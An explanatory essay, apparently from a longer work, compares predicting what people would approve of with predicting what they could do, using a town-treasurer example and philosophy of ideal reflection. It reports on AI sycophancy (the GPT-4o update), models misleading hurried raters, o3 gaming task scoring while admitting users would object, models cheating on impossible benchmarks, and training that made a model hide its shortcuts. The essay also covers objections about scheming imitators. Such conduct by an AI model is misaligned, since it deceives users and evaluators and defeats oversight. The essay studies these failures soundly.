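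Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* finds it in methods that train directly on preferences, sometimes before the first pass through the data is complete.

Developers can collect fresh ratings as the model changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds β*d* ln *k* to the final gold score. Retraining the reward model reduces the damage from unfamiliar answers, but not the ordinary selection effect.

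The experiment's main weakness is that the gold scores came from a model. The smaller reward models had the same basic design, so they may have shared some of its mistakes, and real people might have started to object earlier.

### Rare but enormous errors

The harm from optimisation also depends on how large the predictor's errors can get. Suppose the true values of draft budgets rarely differ by more than a few points, but the predictor's errors occasionally run into the hundreds or thousands. The top-scoring draft out of a million will then rank first almost entirely because of its error. On average, its true value will be about the same as that of a draft picked at random.

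Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. If the errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than extreme values, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings the expected true value back to the average. If the errors have thin enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising.

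Developers often penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence, but heavy-tailed errors in the score can make this penalty ineffective. A model could behave normally 99 times out of 100 and otherwise produce an answer with a spurious score of 10,000, which would raise its average score by about 100 points. If extreme scores were not very rare to begin with, this change would add little KL divergence, so the penalty would be small.

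Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score tens of thousands of pieces of text. One result was ambiguous, but the scores mostly looked thin-tailed, which suggests that heavy-tailed errors are not yet common. Thin tails are not enough to make optimisation safe, because the proofs that optimisation keeps helping apply only when errors are also independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers breaks this condition if the extra length also makes the answers worse.

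### How much optimisation can the ratings support?

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple law for the amount of rating data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. If a reward model learns from *M* comparisons and the language model may move a KL divergence of *K* from its starting point, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

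√min(ln *M*, *K*).

The smaller of *K* and ln *M* limits the gain. If *K* is small, the model can't move far enough to use all the information in the ratings. Once *K* is well above ln *M*, the ratings provide no more information about which answers are best, and moving further risks fitting errors.

The achievable gain grows slowly with the number of ratings. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln *M* from 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the achievable gain by a factor of √2, or about 41%. To test this formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results, including when they added noise to the comparisons.

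If a town has a few hundred ratings from its treasurer, it should therefore let an AI depart only modestly from ordinary budgets. This limit depends on how well the AI can learn her ratings and doesn't show whether they are worth pursuing.

### When people approve of the wrong thing

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of an AI to tell people what they want to hear, and predicting approval more accurately makes it worse. Suppose 70% of users give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises their plan, and 60% to one that points out a serious flaw in it. A reward model trained on a hundred ratings of each kind of answer could easily miss the difference. With a million ratings it would learn the difference almost exactly, and training would then favour praise.

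OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how this can happen in a real product. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

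OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good. A trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response. It finished the release on 25 April, began withdrawing the new version three days later, and called the decision to launch "the wrong call". Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

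Since the trial users seem to have liked the update, even perfect predictions of their ratings would probably have supported releasing it. The episode is weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Nobody outside the company can tell how sycophantic the model would have been without the new ratings.

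A similar problem can arise without flattery. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The people judging it presumably wanted it to hold the ball, but they based their approval on what they could see.

### Do models learn to mislead raters?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. It compared the reward used in training, the judgements of real people, and whether the answers were correct. The predictor of approval is at fault if training raises the reward but people dislike the results, whereas human approval itself is at fault if people approve more often but the answers are no more often correct.

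In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In another, it wrote a computer program. Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program, and paid them more for correct judgments.

| Training reward | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% |
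| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. On questions with the task-specific reward, raters ended up less accurate than chance. They also accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. Raters' comments showed that the trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the raters' own tests.

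The reward for programs shows that predicting approval more accurately can make a measure a worse training target. Wen and colleagues noticed that raters usually checked a program with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest ones. This reward correlated with raters' judgements at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another. Actual correctness correlated with those judgements at only 0.49, so the simple tests predicted approval better than correctness did.

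These results need a large caveat. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the study's code and found what they describe as major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

The human judgements still suggest that models trained on a badly flawed reward can produce work that fools hurried raters, but they are not good evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to do so. Wen and colleagues also used models with about 7 billion parameters, far less capable than current ones. More capable models might make fewer mistakes, but a rater could find those mistakes harder to notice in three minutes.

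### Acting against a correct prediction

An AI may also know that people would object and carry on anyway. This gap between knowing and caring came up in the debate over whether a powerful AI would misread its instructions. By 2025, researchers could look for this gap in real systems.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models, chiefly OpenAI's o3, that gamed the scoring of programming and research tasks instead of doing the work. After o3 produced a plan to game one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that it had done what the user wanted, so it did not correctly predict the user's view in every case.

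On one large set of tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, where it could see the full scoring method. Telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect on the task where METR tried it. Even when METR presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to game the scoring in 14 of 20 attempts. People doing METR's tasks had a financial reason to score well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

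o3 could describe the intended behaviour and explain why cheating was wrong, so misunderstanding explains its cheating less well than it explains older cases. METR contrasts o3 with a program that learned to collect points in a boat-racing game without finishing the race. That program had no general knowledge of races or of what its designers wanted.

METR asked its question after o3 had made the plan, so the answer shows that o3 could recognise the plan as unwelcome, but not that it considered the user's reaction while planning. A model may also treat an artificial test as a game in which clever tricks are allowed. And programs calculated the scores, so o3 was not pursuing predicted approval when it cheated. METR's more likely explanation is that training rewarded high scores on similar tasks more effectively than it rewarded respect for users' intentions.

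NIST, the US standards agency, describes another test, in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks that a model can pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. If the main cause were a failure to understand what people want, we would expect more capable models to cheat less.

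Training a model against visible signs of cheating can hide the cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026): during the run, signs of gaming in the model's solutions became 26% more common, while words about gaming in its reasoning became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

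The model may have learned to predict which sentences would be penalised and left them out. But training can also make particular words rarer without the model representing anyone's disapproval, so these results are weaker evidence that a model acted against a prediction than o3's answers are. The results come from a small run that was not part of any production model, although Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon also tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. Google cites the run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

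### Would predicted ability hold up better?

People mostly use predictions of ability to measure things. An exam board wants to know how hard a question is, and has no reason to search for questions that the predictor overrates. Comparing such a predictor with a reward model under heavy optimisation is therefore unfair unless the predictor is optimised against just as heavily.

Suppose the town tells an AI to find the plan that saves the most money among those a predictor classifies as feasible, meaning that the treasurer could carry them out by Friday. The AI considers 1,000 plans, of which 100 are feasible. The predictor correctly classifies 95% of the feasible plans and 95% of the infeasible ones, so 95 feasible plans and 45 of the 900 infeasible ones pass.

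If the AI chose at random from these 140 plans, it would pick an infeasible one about 32% of the time. But it picks the plan that would save the most if it worked, and such plans are often the hardest to carry out, such as renegotiating forty contracts in three days. If the 45 infeasible plans all have larger projected savings than the feasible ones, the AI will always choose an infeasible plan, even though its predictor is 95% accurate. Telling it to choose the plan with the highest predicted chance of success wouldn't help much, because the safest plan is usually to change almost nothing.

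The same mathematics applies to predicting what humans could do and what they would endorse. Gao and colleagues' selection formula covers any score made up of a true value and an independent error, including a score for how hard an exam question is. The share of a high score that reflects the true value equals the squared correlation between the score and the true value. That share would be about a fifth for Claude Opus 5's ratings of medical questions and about four fifths for the best simulation of students solving fraction problems.

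Kwa and colleagues' result about enormous errors is just as general. A predicted chance of success is partly protected from such errors because it can't exceed 100%, whereas a reward model's score usually has no upper limit. But developers could also build a model of approval that outputs a chance of approval, so this advantage comes from the format of the score.

An AI could also ignore a correct prediction about what someone can do. If its training rewarded ambitious plans, it might recommend one while predicting that the treasurer would fail to carry it out.

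The main difference due to what is being predicted is that a good description can change what people approve of, but not what they can do. If an AI predicts that a treasurer can renegotiate forty contracts by Friday, and she tries and fails, everyone can see that the prediction was wrong. If it wrongly predicts that she will like a draft budget, showing her the draft will expose that mistake too. But if she likes the draft because it hides the deficit, asking her again won't reveal the problem.

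Even this advantage depends on a test that measures real success. METR's tasks measured what AI systems could do, but the models found ways to get high scores without doing the work. An AI choosing plans for the treasurer could similarly favour plans whose definition of success is easy to meet, such as "contact every contractor".

Most of the apparent difference between predicting ability and predicting endorsement therefore comes from how people use the predictions. Both kinds of prediction fail when an AI searches for their errors, and neither can make an AI act on the prediction. Predictions of ability do have an advantage when someone can check success independently and soon. But with a ten-year plan to repair the water mains, most of the money might be gone before the town learned that the treasurer couldn't carry it out.

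## Can anyone predict what people would endorse on reflection?

Nobody can test a prediction of what the treasurer would endorse on reflection, because nobody can say when she has reflected enough. A ten-year plan to repair the water mains, by contrast, eventually succeeds or fails, even if the town finds out too late. To make the prediction about the treasurer definite, someone first has to define ideal reflection, and philosophers have proposed many definitions.

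### Five definitions of ideal reflection

The usual reason for idealising is that people want things by mistake. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an article co-written by the LessWrong user crazy88, gives the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water. She wouldn't want to drink it if she knew it was bleach.

Asking what a fully informed person would want creates a new problem. Someone who plans to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would already know, so she wouldn't want to look it up. In 1986, Peter Railton proposed solving this by asking what the informed version would want the ordinary person to want.

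Roderick Firth (1952) had instead imagined an *ideal observer* who need not resemble the person at all. A summary from EPFL, a Swiss university, lists the observer's traits: knowledge of every non-moral fact, unlimited powers of perception, no personal stake, no passions, consistency, and normality in all other respects. David Lewis (1989) and Michael Smith (1994) proposed further versions, and Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed one as a goal for a very powerful AI. Each would give a predictor a different job:

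| Account | What a predictor would have to predict |
|---|---|
| Firth | Whether an all-knowing, impartial observer would approve of delaying the repairs |
| Railton | What a fully informed treasurer would want the actual treasurer to seek |
| Lewis | What people like her would want to want, after imagining each option as fully as possible |
| Smith | What she would want herself to do if she were fully rational |
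| Yudkowsky | Which wishes humanity would share if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were |

Someone predicting the reactions of Firth's observer needs to know about the pipes but not about the treasurer's own desires, while someone using Railton's account needs to know a lot about her. Smith expects all fully rational people to converge on the same desires about what to do in a given situation. If they wouldn't, then on his account there is no correct answer to predict.

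Of the five accounts, only Yudkowsky's includes instructions for when the prediction is poor. He describes Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond that is really in box B. Extrapolating Fred's wish is easy, because he would agree to take box B as soon as he looked inside. It is harder to predict what code Fred would want for an AI if he were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of AI. He would need years of education to answer, and different possible Freds would write different code.

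Yudkowsky therefore suggests measuring three things. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the present Fred. As these increase, the AI should become reluctant to act on a wish but stay fairly willing to heed a warning. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this might not justify encouraging people to eat cheesecake, but probably would justify stopping them from destroying it. The AI should stop if humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate.

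### Could anyone anticipate an ideal observer?

In *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006), Jason Kawall replies to several philosophers who object that ordinary people cannot know how an all-knowing being would react. He points out that we can predict what a bat will do without experiencing echolocation, as long as we have a reliable method. We can be confident that an ideal observer would disapprove of torture. Nobody has given any reason to think that the observer's view of a white lie would depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, though it is possible. Kawall takes the commitments of the social activist Dorothy Day as good evidence of what a virtuous observer would approve of, because she knew a great deal about poverty and devoted her life to relieving it.

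This reply is convincing for easy cases, which are also the cases where AI predicts people's present approval best. The comparison with bats is less helpful for hard cases, because zoologists can check their predictions by watching bats, but nobody can check a prediction about an ideal observer. Kawall argues that someone with a reliable method can have moral knowledge without being able to prove that it is reliable. That may be true, but a town deciding whether to trust an AI's predictions would want some evidence that they were reliable.

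### Can one adviser compare every life?

David Sobel argued in 1994 that even an ideal version of a person may be unable to tell her which life is best. As crazy88's article explains, his argument relies on the claims that people can evaluate some lives only by living them and that living one life can leave someone unable to experience another without bias. For example, someone who has spent thirty years in a monastery can't find out what those years would have been like for a person who had never thought about religion.

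Amnesia might solve this if the adviser lived one life, forgot it, lived the next, and recovered all her memories at the end. Sobel replies that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, so she might still misjudge it, and that the process might drive her mad. She might also decide that her ordinary self would be better off dead, much as we might feel about living with severe brain damage. A person's outlook also changes over time, so that person would have many ideal advisers, who might disagree.

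The article suggests replacing the single adviser with a parliament. A computer would simulate many versions of the treasurer, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and they would vote and trade with each other. Nobody would need amnesia, and disagreement would no longer make the method fail. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes a 2016 version of Yudkowsky's proposal that uses a similar method for all of humanity, with delegates representing billions of people.

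But no member of the treasurer's parliament would have the experience to compare her own life with all the others. Someone would also have to choose the members and the voting rule. If most of the treasurer's possible lives would drive her mad, most members of a parliament chosen at random would be mad.

Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that it is coherent to imagine a single adviser who could fully appreciate every life a person might lead. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) contrasts choosing a life with choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream. Someone can try both flavours without changing her tastes, but a normal person has to be sympathetic to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, and insensitive to fully appreciate a life of determined insensitivity. An adviser who could do both would have to change so readily that she might have no personality left from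 which to prefer either life. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine.

Rosati also asked why people should care what their advisers want. The adviser needs empathy to understand how the treasurer's bluntness hurts her friends. If the treasurer has no empathy, she may care no more about this advice than someone who hates chocolate cares what a chocolate-obsessed version of herself would order. Beaulieu responds in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that people's ideals about what kind of person to be partly motivate them. If the treasurer wishes she were kinder, the adviser's empathy may carry some authority with her.

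Don Loeb (1995) raised more practical difficulties. Learning everything relevant would take many lifetimes, and a person's judgment might change with each new fact. If she learned only the science of her own day, what is good for her would depend on when she lived.

These objections are strongest for choices between whole lives. The treasurer can judge the repair delay with the engineers' report and some legal advice, without having experienced another way of life. Crazy88's article adds that some errors are tolerable when an AI only estimates a person's good, but a philosopher who defines that good as what the person's adviser would recommend needs a clear answer in every case.

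Still, some choices have no stable answer. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist considers someone who will prefer being single if she marries and prefer being married if she doesn't. A predictor could be certain of both facts and still be unable to tell which option she would endorse.

### Who decides how she should reflect?

A small change in how we ask what someone would endorse on reflection can reverse the answer. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) imagines a man whose strongest desire is never to become less intelligent than he was, and who would rather die. Railton would have us ask a perfectly intelligent version of this man what he would want if he were in the ordinary man's condition. That would be a terrible decline for him, so he would want to die, even though the ordinary man hasn't declined at all. One repair is to ask the idealised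 man to suppose that he is, and always has been, the ordinary one. He would then advise taking a course in logic. The two questions seem to express the same idea, but an AI that predicted both answers correctly would give very different advice depending on which question it used.

Carlsmith discusses a more general problem in *On the limits of idealized values*. Suppose a novel regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. A perfect predictor would know what she would think if she read it and if she didn't. But whether she is an egoist on reflection depends on whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel.

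Even if we require full information, so that she reads everything, she might end up with different values depending on the order in which she reads the books. And nobody remotely like her could know everything. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This being says that the result isn't conscious but is "kind of like happiness", and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. By assumption, Carlsmith would agree if he became that being, but it's unclear whether he should trust it now.

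David Enoch has argued that it makes no sense to idealise someone's desires if those desires are what make things good for her. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sets out Enoch's comparison with a watch. We clean a watch and replace its batteries because we want it to show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading made it that time, we would have no reason to repair it. Similarly, if the treasurer's desires make things good for her, and there is no independent fact for them to match, it's hard to see why we should improve them first.

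Sobel answers that information shows people what they are choosing. A careful test of which ice cream someone likes best would have her clean her palate between flavours, so that no other taste interferes. The test doesn't assume that one flavour is objectively best. Sobel's argument is a good reason to give the treasurer the engineers' report, but other features of ideal reflection, such as calm, empathy and consistency, need a different justification. Carlsmith asks why someone's calm judgements should count for more than her heated ones, and learning more about the water pipes doesn't answer that question.

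The treasurer's current preference may not settle which kind of reflection to use, because she may be torn about that too, and her preference could be a mistake. Asking which kind she would favour if she were idealised is circular, because we would first have to choose how to idealise her. It also doesn't help much to require that people who go through the procedure approve of it afterwards, since someone brainwashed into valuing nothing but paperclips would probably be grateful for the brainwashing.

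Carlsmith's argument is strong because it applies even to an AI with unlimited computing power and perfect data. If the AI could correctly predict everything the treasurer would say under every possible kind of reflection, someone would still have to make a value judgment about which kind counts. A similar problem arises in inferring her goals from a complete record of her behaviour, because someone has to decide which of her choices were mistakes.

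### When reflection calls for drastic change

Most of the examples so far involve modest corrections, but if some philosophical arguments are right, people should abandon large parts of their morality. According to *evolutionary debunking arguments*, evolution shaped our values by favouring those that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were morally true. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, compare learning this to discovering that someone gave you a pill to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you would no longer have any reason to hold it.

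Some of these arguments challenge something specific, such as the tendency to put human interests before those of animals. Suppose the treasurer buys the cheapest meat for the town's schools without considering how the animals lived. After hearing the argument, she might decide that this was seriously wrong, or that the argument must be faulty because its conclusion is absurd. Predicting what she would endorse requires predicting which conclusion she would reach, and there are no records of her accepting or rejecting a comparable argument.

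More ambitious versions target every moral belief. If she accepted one of those, she might conclude that she had no reason to endorse anything, including any method for correcting her values. Dale and Saad stress that all these arguments are very controversial. Sharon Street, for example, favours the response that moral truths depend on our attitudes, so it doesn't matter that evolution shaped those attitudes. But even an unsound argument could change what she endorses. A predictor might correctly forecast that a bad argument would persuade her without settling whether ideal reflection should include hearing it.

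### What happens when people do reflect

No experiment can test ideal reflection, but researchers can test whether ordinary reflection leads people to stable views or to agreement. In the Texas deliberative polls, a weekend of discussion greatly increased support for paying more for renewable energy. But discussion can change people's views without bringing them closer together. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,601 cases from 21 deliberative polls, counting each small group's discussion of each issue as one case, and found that discussion did not routinely make group members' views more alike. This suggests that people weren't simply conforming to their group, but also that a weekend of informed discussion often leaves disagreements in place.

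Thinking up reasons for a view they never held can move people towards it. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people for their opinions on political issues, then secretly altered some of the answers to show the opposite position. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations. Those who missed them shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was still there a week later. The shift was considerably larger among people who also had to give arguments for the answers. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results.

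This effect is known as *choice blindness*. A large study in Argentina by Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) also found that people often accepted altered answers, but opinions they held confidently were much harder to manipulate. Unlike earlier research in Sweden, it found no change in how people intended to vote. So an AI should find it harder to predict the treasurer's considered view on subjects she has barely thought about than on those she already has firm opinions about.

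Expertise doesn't reliably protect moral judgments from bias. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave professional philosophers and other academics moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The order of the dilemmas affected the philosophers' judgments as much as the other academics'. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider different versions of the case didn't reduce the effect, and neither did expertise on the specific issue. Horvath and Wiegmann (2022), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five biases and found expert ethicists slightly less susceptible than other people to some of them.

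Reflection seems to work better when people can see that they have broken a rule they accept. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 (otherwise losing $1) and a 33% chance of winning $16 (otherwise losing $2). On average, these bets pay $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 participants, 127 did this every time they chose the safer bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979 but replicated it.

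In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked participants which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When their choices broke those rules, many participants revised the choices to fit. An AI could have predicted these revisions from the rules people had accepted. Predicting what someone would endorse in a moral dilemma is harder, because two things she cares about usually conflict and no rule she has accepted settles which should take priority.

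These experiments show that how people arrive at a view can affect which view they reach, at least over short periods. They all lasted between a few minutes and about a week. Years of reflection might remove the effects of question order and false feedback, but anyone who expects ideal reflection to converge needs to explain why those effects would disappear.

### Ten years of training or ten years of reflection

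Predictions of ability can be just as hypothetical. Whether the treasurer could refinance the town's debt after ten years of training depends on who teaches her, how hard she works and whether she stays healthy. If "training" could include vastly enlarging her brain, she could do almost anything, and we would learn very little about her from that. So idealised ability also needs a limit on how much she may change.

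The main difference is that success at refinancing depends on whether the town pays less interest, not on her later opinion. We can therefore compare training programmes by how often their graduates succeed. We can't rank ways of reflecting by their results unless we already know which results are right.

Also, "could" requires only one successful route. Suppose ten training programmes are open to her and three would make her able to refinance the debt. Then she could learn to do it, even though the other seven would fail, and adding more programmes can only increase what she could do. Now suppose she could reflect on the repair delay in ten equally reasonable ways, and would endorse it after seven and reject it after three. She has no single considered view for an AI to predict, and adding more ways to reflect may only add more disagreement.

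Fixing the conditions in advance would make predictions of endorsement testable too. An AI could predict what she would say after a month with the engineers' report, and the town could check by asking her then. But as with a deliberative poll, her answer would show only what she approved of at that later date.

The contrast between ability and endorsement is much weaker for tasks where success is partly a matter of taste. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts, but Brod published them. Kafka's ability as a novelist evidently didn't depend on his own later opinion of his work, but it is hard to explain what made him a great novelist without mentioning what readers value. To predict whether the treasurer could write a great novel after ten years of practice, we would have to forecast both what she would write and whether people would admire it on reflection.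 Predicting ability is then at least as hard as predicting endorsement.

In philosophy, too, experts can often agree that an argument is invalid, but they may disagree for centuries about whether a valid one is important or has true premises. If we defined success as publishing in a leading journal, we would be predicting what editors approve of. Predicting who could write a good AI safety proposal would be difficult for the same reason, since the researchers who scored proposals for *TASTE* initially agreed with each other barely more often than chance.

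The treasurer can use arithmetic to check whether a budget balances, but whether it is a good budget depends on how much the town should care about low taxes, sound pipes and future residents. Predicting what people could do is therefore easier only for tasks with an agreed goal, and many of the most important things people do don't have one.

But some predictions of endorsement are very easy. Carlsmith describes Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a robot and isn't conscious. We can be fairly sure that he would stop wanting this if he knew. When a person's goal is clear and her only mistake is factual, predicting what she would endorse may be much easier than predicting what she could achieve after ten years of training.

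### Is there a fact to predict?

Whether endorsement is harder to predict than ability in general depends on what makes a considered view correct. Moral realists believe that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, we could in principle judge ways of reflecting by how often they reach the truth. Endorsement would then be more like ability, but in practice we couldn't check conclusions about value the way we can check the town's interest payments. The treasurer might also reflect for years and reach the wrong conclusion, so an AI that predicted her conclusion perfectly could still be wrong about what is valuable.

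Others hope that all reasonable ways of reflecting would reach the same conclusions, even without an independent truth to explain the agreement. Then it wouldn't matter which way we chose, and predicting her considered view would be difficult, but the same kind of problem as predicting the results of ten years' training. If the question is what a whole town would endorse, its residents would also have to converge with each other. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, asks whether even idealised advisers might rank the same options differently, in which case someone would have to decide how to combine their rankings.

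A person's possible idealised selves might also agree on some questions but not others. Carlsmith doubts that many of his would want to eat as many bricks as they can, and he compares the uncertain cases to baldness, which is real even though nobody can say exactly who counts as bald. On this view, an AI could predict with confidence that the treasurer would never endorse poisoning the reservoir. For the repair delay, the most accurate answer might be that she would endorse it after some kinds of reflection and reject it after others. Whether endorsement is easier to predict than ability would then depend on the question, and some questions about endorsement would have no definite answer.

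The view Carlsmith himself favours gives prediction a smaller role. He thinks no hypothetical version of a person has authority over her unless she chooses to give it some. An AI could correctly predict what the treasurer would think after a month with the engineers, after a month with the lawyers, and after reading the egoist novel, but she would still have to decide which of those future selves to listen to.

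## Which AI designs depend on one prediction rather than the other?

Suppose the town asks an AI to help with next year's budget. An imitator would predict what the treasurer would write, and write that. An approval-directed agent would predict how she would rate each possible draft and choose the one with the highest predicted rating. A third kind of assistant would try to increase her *empowerment*, meaning her influence over what happens. It might collect quotes from contractors so that she has more plans to choose from. This assistant has to predict what she could do with its help, but not which budget she wants.

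### Imitation and the case for its safety

An imitator doesn't need to know why people act as they do. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that copying people in this way is unlikely to lead to human extinction:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few people who gained it would accept human extinction.
3. So an AI that took control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of a person.
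4. An advanced imitator will imitate people well.
5. So it is very unlikely to do this.

The first premise is true, but nobody has had the means to take total control, so history is weak evidence of what people would do if they could. The argument is more convincing for an AI that copies human limits as well as human motives, because such an AI would be no more able to take over than a person is.

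Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which suppose that some part of the imitator could pursue its own ends. Yudkowsky argued that a good predictor has to decide what to think about, so the part that decides this might seize resources to improve its predictions. They reply that this part has only ever observed its choices affecting a computation, so the simplest model of what its choices do would leave out the rest of the world. Yudkowsky also pointed out that a system that can simulate human planning must be able to plan. They answer that the system can work out a plan without carrying it out. For example, a simulated manager may work out which emails would get a computer built without those emails being sent.

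Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a system that behaves well during training so that training won't change its goals, then pursues those goals later. Cohen and Hutter argue that in an imitator, the scheming part would do nothing except let the rest of the system imitate people, so training would probably replace it with something simpler. They admit that this argument is not conclusive and depends on how developers build the system.

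Two of the objections are more exotic. Christiano suggested that a predictor might take seriously the idea that distant intelligent beings are producing its data and could insert harmful "mistakes". Cohen and Hutter think the predictor would favor simpler explanations of the same data. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined an AI that comes to believe it is a character in a story about a machine taking over the world. But an imitator would continue the story as a human author would, and no human author knows a plan that would work.

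The objection most relevant to predicting ability comes from the AI researcher David Krueger, who argues that an imitator might learn "do this as well as possible" instead of "do this as a human would", because the first rule is often simpler. Cohen and Hutter reply that an AI clever enough to take over the world could tell a human plan from an optimal one. That seems right for world domination, but language models do make this mistake on a smaller scale. They often predict more rational choices than people actually make, and an imitator that overestimates people in this way would not stay within human limits.

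### Small mistakes and unfamiliar situations

An imitator can also drift away from the person it copies. One odd decision may lead to a situation the treasurer never faced, where the AI has nothing to copy and makes more mistakes. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) cites an earlier result that if an imitator errs with probability ε per step in familiar situations, it may make as many as *T*²ε errors over *T* steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 10 errors over 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if mistakes never led to further mistakes.

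Their solution is an imitator that asks for help. It keeps several models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. Suppose one model gives a 90% chance that the treasurer will renew the insurance and a 10% chance that she will ask for bids, while another gives 70% and 30%. The imitator renews with probability 70%, asks for bids with probability 10%, and asks the treasurer what to do the remaining 20% of the time. The three researchers proved that if the imitator starts with a good enough model of the person among its candidates, an event that would be very unlikely with the person in charge also has a limited probability with the imitator in charge.

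They illustrated this with a simulated travel agency whose clients leave if their restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. In most steps no client needed a recommendation, so the imitator asked for help with a larger share of its actual decisions than 487 in 32,768. The full method also takes too much computation to use outside simple cases.

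The main practical drawback of imitation is that it stops at roughly human performance, although an imitator may work faster and more cheaply than the person it copies. Developers usually want more than that, so they follow imitation with reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't cover this second step. They think an AI trained to achieve long-term goals as competently as possible is much more dangerous than an imitator.

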